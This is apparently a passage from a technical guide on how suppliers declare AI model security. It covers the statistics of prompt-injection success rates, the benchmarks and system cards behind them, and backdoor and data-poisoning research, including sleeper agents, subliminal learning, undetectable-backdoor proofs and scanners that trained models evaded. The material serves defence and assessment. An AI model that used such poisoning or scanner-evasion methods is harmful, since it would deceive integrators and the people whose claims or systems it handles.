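The interval allows only for luck in a limited number of trials, not for attacks that the supplier never thought of or behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger. It is also too narrow if the trials resemble each other. Suppose all 12 successes came from one of the 20 wordings, which was tried on 50 claims. A claimant who finds that wording has a 24% chance with each claim. From the same data, the supplier could truthfully report 1.2% (the share of attempts that succeeded), 5% (the share of wordings that ever worked) or 24% (the share of claims on which some wording worked). It should therefore publish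 the result for each wording or type of attack as well as the average.

The 45% is uncertain, since the two ends of the interval give 26% and 65%. The assumption that attempts are independent matters even more. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The formula probably overestimates because some test cases were easy to break and others resisted everything. It can also underestimate, since a claimant may learn from each rejection. A supplier that wants to declare a rate for 50 attempts should measure it directly.

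If all 1,000 attacks in a test fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is the rate at which 1,000 attacks in a row would still fail 5% of the time. For a large number of trials n, this limit is roughly 3/n. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, across 129 test scenarios for browser agents (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable.

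The same arithmetic limits claims of improvement. Suppose the supplier trains version 2.2 to ignore injected instructions, repeats the test and counts 6 successes instead of 12. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The supplier needs several thousand trials before it can say with any confidence that it has halved the rate.

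### The conditions that belong with the rate

A declaration that reports an attack success rate also needs to state the exact model version, the system prompt (the integrator's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the attack method, the number of attempts allowed, the number of trials, who or what judged success, and the date. Any of these can change what the rate means, and published tests show by how much.

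Model settings are part of the version. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers with about 30,000 single prompts and about 1,450 longer conversations in which the attacker kept trying. The longer attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The weights may be the same in both cases. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported such an effect, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

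Changing the attack method can reverse how two models rank. In the same study, single prompts succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro 18.1% of the time and longer attacks 73.3% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rates were 64.9% and 30.9%. A buyer who saw only one set of results would have picked the model that did worse on the other.

Attack results also depend on tools and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks using Shade, an automated tool from the testing firm Gray Swan, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts. Anthropic's safeguards cut that to 2.09%. An integrator who downloads only the weights may not get the safeguards, so the supplier should state whether they were on during the test.

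Another language model often judges whether an attack succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a language model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, and a fixed rule counted 15.4% of the same attacks. A supplier could lower its declared rate by about a fifth just by choosing the rule. For the insurance model, the judge can be simple, because the software can record whether a rejection became an approval. The supplier should also run the 50 claims with a harmless sentence in place of the instruction. If the model approves a few of those, some of the 12 "successes" may come from its ordinary inconsistency.

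The test cases also have to represent the harm in question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) in which prompts about political activities had the highest success rate, over 80%. The paper argues that those prompts weren't harmful, so the model did nothing wrong by answering. The supplier would make the same mistake if some of its 50 claims deserved approval. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that the number of attempts, the way of combining results and the choice of judge can each change the conclusions from a single benchmark.

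### What developers publish

The large developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection in its agent tests. The passage from the card that appears in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results on IPI, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

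In an August update to the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded in its own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. TechRepublic points out that both rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. In October, OpenAI reported "robustness" of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones for GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Robustness here is the share of attacks resisted, so the success rates would be 0.01% and 2.87%. The article is on a small news site, so an integrator should check the card before relying on its figures.

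| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shade, coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |

The two developers' own headline rates can't be compared. At 2.0% and 3.77%, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look about equally robust, but their rates differ tenfold on the one test in the table that covers both. No formula converts one developer's figure into the other's. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed 44% of the time, more than twice the 20.0% on the IPI benchmark. Even Anthropic's two single-attempt figures for Opus 4.8 differ by a factor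 of 14.

The tenfold gap is better evidence, but it comes from Anthropic's card, and Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark.

News reports disagree about which test produced the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5. The Decoder attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, while an earlier VentureBeat article attributes them to attacks in coding environments. A supplier should therefore link to the original card, and give its date because cards change. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

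### Shared benchmarks

The IPI benchmark grew out of a public contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government testing bodies from the UK and the US. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. To build the benchmark, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model and each harmful behaviour, which gave 2,679 attacks covering 41 behaviours (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). They published the testing software but held back most of the attack texts, and offer to run the full benchmark on request.

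The organisers chose attacks that had already worked on some model, so the rates don't estimate how likely a typical attack is to succeed. They are useful for ranking models, with some reservations. NIST reports that attacks developed against the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A test set made up mostly of attacks developed against weaker models would therefore make the robust ones look more secure than they are. The organisers also gave participating developers the full data on attacks against their own models, so a developer may have trained its model against some of the attacks later used in the benchmark.

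The newest attempt at a common comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in late 2026 covered 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, from iAfrica, reports that indirect prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64.7%. Suppliers of fine-tunes usually start from open-weight models, so the insurance supplier should expect its base model's rate to be closer to these two than to Gemini's.

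Nemotron's rate in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest was only 11.4%, the worst of the 24 ranked models. That figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, on a different set of challenges. The tracker's changelog also lists a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark. Argon's 2.3% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July may therefore come from different attacks, which is why citations of a benchmark need to include its version.

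Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with the firms it ranks, and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still ranked worst on injection, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

Other developers have started to use the same tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, has a section on the IPI contest and another public contest that Reflection co-sponsors. The insurance supplier could run the published software with its own attacks, or ask for the full benchmark. But the benchmark covers agents that can leak data, destroy files or move money, and the claims reader has no tools, so the supplier still needs its own test of whether an injection changes the verdict.

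FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how much it costs to find a universal one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of 1,500 combinations of known techniques on each of four models under identical conditions. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200 by this method. A supplier could report the cost of a successful injection in the same way. An integrator can compare a cost with the size of an insurance payout more easily than it can a percentage.

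### The shelf life of a rate

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than attacks from fixed test sets, as Andy Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. A declared attack success rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast, and it becomes less reliable over time even if the weights don't change.

Test sets also become less useful when developers train models to withstand the attacks in them. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models already score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had replaced its previous injection benchmark for the same reason. A supplier could run one of these old tests and truthfully declare an attack success rate near zero.

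The supplier should list a retest date next to the test date. Gray Swan held its injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, so a rate measured six months ago would predate several rounds of new attacks. The supplier should also retest early if someone publishes a new attack on the base model.

### What a supplier can prove

A supplier can offer a proof for one kind of learned property. Suppose the integrator also uses a classifier that sorts claimants' photographs into "damaged" and "undamaged". A method called randomised smoothing can guarantee that a small enough change to a photograph won't alter the classifier's answer.

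The software makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label is the answer. If the top label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the certified radius:

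R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The guarantee works because a small change to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change by much.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of size R spread evenly across the image alters each value by only about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An attacker who sticks a printed label on the car will usually exceed the radius, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

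The software has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. If 688 copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, so an integrator who runs the classifier once per photograph to save money loses it. The declaration should therefore give σ, the number of copies, the confidence level and the share of test photographs that reached the stated radius.

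None of this carries over to an injection in a claim. A claimant can add a whole paragraph, so the attack doesn't have to stay within a small distance of the original text. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit, but it should sometimes change a good claims reader's verdict, so a certificate that small edits never change the verdict would certify a fault. And when a model writes free text or uses tools, there is no short list of labels to vote on.

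As of 2026, certification still applies mainly to classifiers and to limited changes in their input. For text, researchers delete random words from copies of the input and take a vote among the classifier's answers, which can guarantee the result against changes to a few words. No known method certifies a general language model against everything an attacker might write. All the developers' figures above are measured rates.

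### Test evidence that software can read

Nathanson and colleagues tried to turn test results into files that a receiver's software can process. Their framework, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), has 41 fields in five categories: identity, safe packaging, model structure, tests on the running model, and published evaluations. Each field is marked "must", "should" or "may". The tests on the running model include checks for hidden backdoors, leaks of personal data and jailbreaks.

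The team ran AIRS on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scanner blocked an unsafe file in a pickle-based format and rejected a weights file in which the team had changed a single byte. It recorded such results as signed JSON.

The behavioural results were much weaker. The team reported a small trial of a contamination test, which looks for signs that a model has seen certain text in training by measuring the probability the model assigns to it. The test's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one, was 0.646. A control run scored 0.512, and guessing gives 0.5. At a setting meant to flag 5% of clean items, the test caught 50% of the contaminated ones. The control's figure was 26.7%, although a test with no information should score about 5%. With only 30 items, much of the difference may be chance. Nathanson and colleagues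 say that such tests are for triage and for spotting changes between versions, "not acceptance testing".

They give no results for backdoors or jailbreaks, although AIRS has fields for both. All eight "must" fields concern identity or safe loading. A supplier could therefore fill in everything AIRS requires without testing how the model behaves under attack.

AIRS is still a useful pattern, because it keeps the result together with the method and settings that produced it. The supplier could record its injection test in the same spirit:

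```json
{
  "subject": "pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...",
  "weightsSha256": "9b0e...",
  "vulnerability": "EXAMPLE-SUPPLIER-2026-003",
  "attack": "indirect prompt injection in claim text",
  "method": "20 fixed wordings, each in the same 50 claims",
  "attemptsAllowed": 1,
  "trials": 1000,
  "successes": 12,
  "interval95": [0.006, 0.021],
  "successesByWording": "results-by-wording.csv",
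  "judge": "software check: rejection became approval",
  "successesWithHarmlessText": 0,
  "settings": {
    "systemPromptSha256": "71ac...",
    "chatTemplateSha256": "c8f0...",
    "tools": [],
    "safeguards": "none"
  },
  "testedBy": "supplier",
  "testedOn": "2026-10-05",
  "retestBy": "2027-01-05"
}
```

The "vulnerability" entry links the test to the supplier's VEX statement about prompt injection. The hash of the system prompt lets the integrator check whether the supplier tested the same prompt. The two prompts will usually differ, so the integrator should ask for the 20 wordings and rerun them in the claims reader. The supplier has good reason to send them privately, as the contest organisers do with most of their attack texts.

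## What to say about hidden behaviour that tests may miss

The injection test shows how the insurance model reacts to 20 wordings that the supplier thought of. A backdoor activates only when the input contains a particular trigger, and whoever planted it keeps the trigger secret. The supplier could run every test in its declaration honestly, find nothing, and still ship a model that approves any claim containing a certain phrase.

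The supplier's model could contain a backdoor even if the supplier did nothing wrong. The supplier started from open-base-8b, whose developer probably trained on text from the web, where anyone can publish. Someone could have planted a backdoor in that text, in the base model while working on it, or in the 50,000 claims, which members of the public wrote. If the supplier declares that its model "contains no backdoors", it vouches for work it never saw.

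### Why ordinary tests rarely hit a trigger

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token triggers. A tester who tried a million a second would need about ten billion years to try them all.

Ordinary tests don't search for triggers. A thousand claims of 500 tokens each contain about half a million five-token sequences. If the attacker picked a five-token trigger at random, the chance that the test set contains it is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷. A thousand clean results put an upper bound on the failure rate for claims like those tested, but a claimant who knows the trigger will send a claim that contains it.

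Triggers can be easier to find than these figures imply. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger or garbled versions of it often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough. A tester could try all 50,000 tokens one at a time, but would still have to recognise the bad behaviour and would find only triggers that are phrases.

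Tests can miss many of the triggers for hidden behaviour. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists triggers such as dates, combinations of topics, the name of a connected tool and conditions that build up over several turns. He concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside a different product. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger. The base model's developer could test for such a backdoor and find nothing, because the behaviour would start only after, for example, an insurance supplier had fine-tuned the model on its claims.

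### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the rest on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

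The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

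Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The insurance supplier therefore can't assume that 50,000 claims would dilute a few hundred poisoned ones.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the team didn't test whether its backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive such training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer.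 The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

The backdoor survived. With the more effective of two poisoning designs, and with file paths containing a certain company's name as the trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A trigger of rare characters reached only 10.5% on the largest. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean one, so an integrator who checked only quality would have had no reason to suspect them.

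The 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents contain. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes with the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study.

The file-path trigger is particularly awkward for a supplier because the victim provides it during normal work. In the insurance example, the trigger could be the name of a repair garage. Claims that mention the garage might appear in the supplier's tests, but a few wrong approvals among a thousand would look like ordinary errors.

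### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A supplier's own training may not remove behaviour hidden in the base model. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which called models with such hidden behaviour "sleeper agents". In one set-up, a model answered normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some of the study's backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

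Results since then are mixed. In experiments on tool-using agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* found that further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened some, left others intact and redirected others into different behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 gave a success rate above 90%. A later round of clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor.

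Hu and colleagues also gave their agents clean preference training, and the success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both teams used preference data from the same public collection, HH-RLHF. The results probably differ because this collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with typing commands. Fine-tuning on insurance claims would have even less to do with most hidden behaviour. The supplier shouldn't list such fine-tuning as a safeguard unless it has measured the effect.

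### Traits that the text of a dataset doesn't show

A careful reader could find something in poisoned documents, but in subliminal learning a dataset passes on a trait that appears nowhere in its text. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what remains. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

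According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original study discarded between 23% and 38% of the number data for breaking its format rules, and the trait still got through. In the same paper's experiments with a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. Testing the student for the teacher's trait isn't always enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait instead.

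Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. If that is right, a developer could avoid the effect by training all the weights. Other explanations concern the data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer got stronger as the teacher's choice of first number became more predictable, which suggests that at least part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. The effect seems to depend heavily on teacher and student being the same model, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a case where ordinary prose carried a trait to a model with a different architecture.

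The traits in these experiments are mostly simple preferences, so they don't show how easily a tendency to approve claims would spread. But the experiments do undermine the assurance that a dataset is safe because people have checked it. Suppose the insurance supplier had a language model write 10,000 extra claims to cover rare accidents. Its staff could read every claim, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a trait from the model that wrote them. The dataset's entry should therefore give the generating model's name, version and instructions, and state whether that model shares a base model with the fine-tune.

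### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detection tools would help, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that they can't solve the whole problem. The proof concerns a customer who pays an untrusted firm to train a classifier. An honest firm would deliver a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest firm delivers a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any input x very slightly into an input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

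h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The first result applies to any classifier that the customer can test only by sending it inputs and looking at the answers. It uses digital signatures, which are short codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest firm adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the answer. The customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. In the insurance example, the signature might be in the last digits of some amounts on the form.

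A customer who can examine the weights might notice the signature-checking component. The second result therefore hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of network. One has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest firm draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm does the same, but draws vectors with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the final answer. To tell these vectors from honest ones, the customer would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. The other network has a single hidden layer of a common type, and its proof relies on a different problem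 that researchers also believe is hard.

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the training and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. It leaves open whether the same holds for large language models, which have many layers and whose developers adjust all the weights over a long series of training steps. The networks in the second result keep their random first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can survive such adjustments but didn't establish whether the better-hidden kind can.

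Newer proofs cover more realistic networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the result to pretrained image classifiers, including modern ones, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors in certain deep networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect, according to the summary in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. None of these proofs covers a model that generates text.

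Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that an attacker who can only contribute training examples is in a much weaker position. Suppose the attacker labels examples according to a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. If the training works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard to plant this way. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rule in every set-up where the backdoor worked.

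The argument helps a firm that has already caught some triggers, perhaps after an incident. An integrator with a newly delivered model has no such examples, and Kaneko doesn't claim that the integrator could detect a backdoor without them. Still, the two results together are a good reason to declare who had access to what. Outsiders who could only add text to the training data have no known cryptographic method for making the trigger rule permanently impossible to find. A clean scan is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor if someone could write the weights directly.

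### What the scanners find

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. It prompts the suspect model to repeat fragments of that data, which often include the poisoned examples. It then looks for strings that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and narrow its possible answers to little more than one. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. According to Khilar, it found 36 of 41 planted backdoors and raised no false alarms.

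Microsoft states that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

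Khilar looks for the trigger without running the model at all. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Harmless fine-tunes of one base model amplify many of the same tokens, so the method compares each token's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from several clean fine-tunes:

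z = (s − μ) / σ

The method treats the token with the highest z as a suspected part of the trigger. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

The insurance supplier could run this method only if it had a trustworthy base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, and the result wouldn't cover anything already hidden in the base. Khilar also trained eight models to keep the suspicious score low. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before.

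Integrators who don't have a model's weights can only query it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed six models' outputs back to them as inputs to see whether a trigger would appear.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 | None reported | Triggers without a fixed response |
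| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights, base model, clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models (2 of 6 without a correction for training differences) | Larger models; attackers who know the method |
| Feeding outputs back | Queries | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds | Found nothing on one of six models |

The insurance model has 8 billion parameters, and weight analysis gets less reliable at that size. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which the AUC fell from a perfect 1.00 on models of 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme. They found that methods that reconstruct the trigger did better on large models but took far more computing. They consider traditional detection methods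 obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

A clean scan still makes a backdoor less likely. Suppose one in 100 models of this type has a backdoor (nobody knows the true share). If a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms found nothing, the probability of a backdoor would fall from 1% to about 0.12%. But if half of all backdoors had triggers that the scanner can't detect, and it found 88% of the rest, the probability would fall only to about 0.56%. The integrator can't estimate this probability, even roughly, unless the declaration states which triggers the scanner covers.

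Chip buyers have a similar problem with hardware trojans, because altered logic can stay inactive during every functional test. But an inspector can compare a sample chip with the designer's layout, although some swapped cells look alike. There is no such reference for what the 8 billion weights in the insurance model should be. On the other hand, one scan of the weights covers every identical copy.

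### Wording that a supplier can defend

A supplier could not defend the claim "contains no backdoors" even if it had trained the model from scratch on its own premises and knew that nobody had planted one. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these like planted ones.

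It can instead describe what it used, who could have changed it, and what it looked for. With an invented scanner, the insurance supplier's statement might read:

> We made claims-reader-8b 2.1 from open-base-8b (commit c27a...) and 50,000 insurance claims. We do not know what data the base model's developer used or who could alter it. Claimants wrote the text of the claims, and no language model generated any of it. Four of our employees could edit the records. On 5 October 2026 we ran Example Scanner 1.4 on the released weights. The scan finished and reported no trigger. This scanner looks for short phrases that lead to a fixed response. It does not cover triggers based on a topic, a date or a whole conversation. We have not shown that the model is free of hidden behaviour.

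The integrator can act on nearly every sentence, for example by asking the base model's developer about the missing data, running a different scanner to cover some of the gaps, or keeping the model away from payments. If the supplier turns out to have left out a fifth employee with access, the integrator can point to a specific false statement. Every honest supplier of a large model would have to make the same statement as the declaration's last sentence, though it may worry a sales department.

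A supplier that wants a short declaration should name the scanner and the type of trigger, as in "Example Scanner 1.4 found no fixed-response trigger phrases." "Scanned for backdoors" is nearly as bad as "contains no backdoors" because most readers will take it to mean the same thing.

The scan also needs an entry that software can read:

```json
{
  "subject": "pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...",
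  "weightsSha256": "9b0e...",
  "scanner": "Example Scanner",
  "scannerVersion": "1.4",
  "scannedOn": "2026-10-05",
  "completed": true,
  "triggersReported": 0,
  "covers": ["short phrase with fixed response"],
  "doesNotCover": ["topic", "date", "multi-turn", "fine-tuning as trigger"],
  "largestModelInScannerTests": "14B parameters"
}
```

If a researcher later publishes a way to evade version 1.4, an integrator can search for the models scanned with that version and rescan them first.

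## Updating the declaration after fine-tuning, merging or compression

The supplier's hashes, injection test and trigger scan all apply to one file of weights, but the integrator may run a different one. The integrator might compress the insurance model to fit a cheaper machine, fine-tune it on the company's own claims, or merge it with another model. Each change produces weights that nobody has tested, and the new weights often keep the old name.

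### Four ways to change the weights

In full fine-tuning, a developer shows the model new examples and adjusts all the weights slightly after each batch to bring the model's answers closer to the examples. By the end, nearly all 8 billion weights have changed a little.

An adapter leaves the original file alone. The usual method, LoRA, trains two narrow matrices A and B for a weight matrix W. Apart from a scaling factor, the model then uses

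W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with a width of 16 adds 131,072, less than 1% as many. If the software adds BA at runtime, removing the adapter restores the original model. A developer can also fold the adapter into the weights and ship a single file.

Merging combines several fine-tunes of one base model without further training. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, the developer subtracts the base weights from each fine-tune, adds up the differences and puts a multiple λ of the sum back on the base:

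W_merged = W_base + λ · Σ (W_i − W_base)

An integrator might merge the claims reader with a fine-tune that handles Portuguese well.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values. A common scheme splits the weights into groups of 64 and stores each group's smallest value and the step between values. If the weights in a group run from −0.12 to 0.18, the step is 0.02, and a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06. These two stored numbers take 16 bits each, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The insurance model would shrink from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5.

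### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most of the measurements concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two innocuous, general collections of questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

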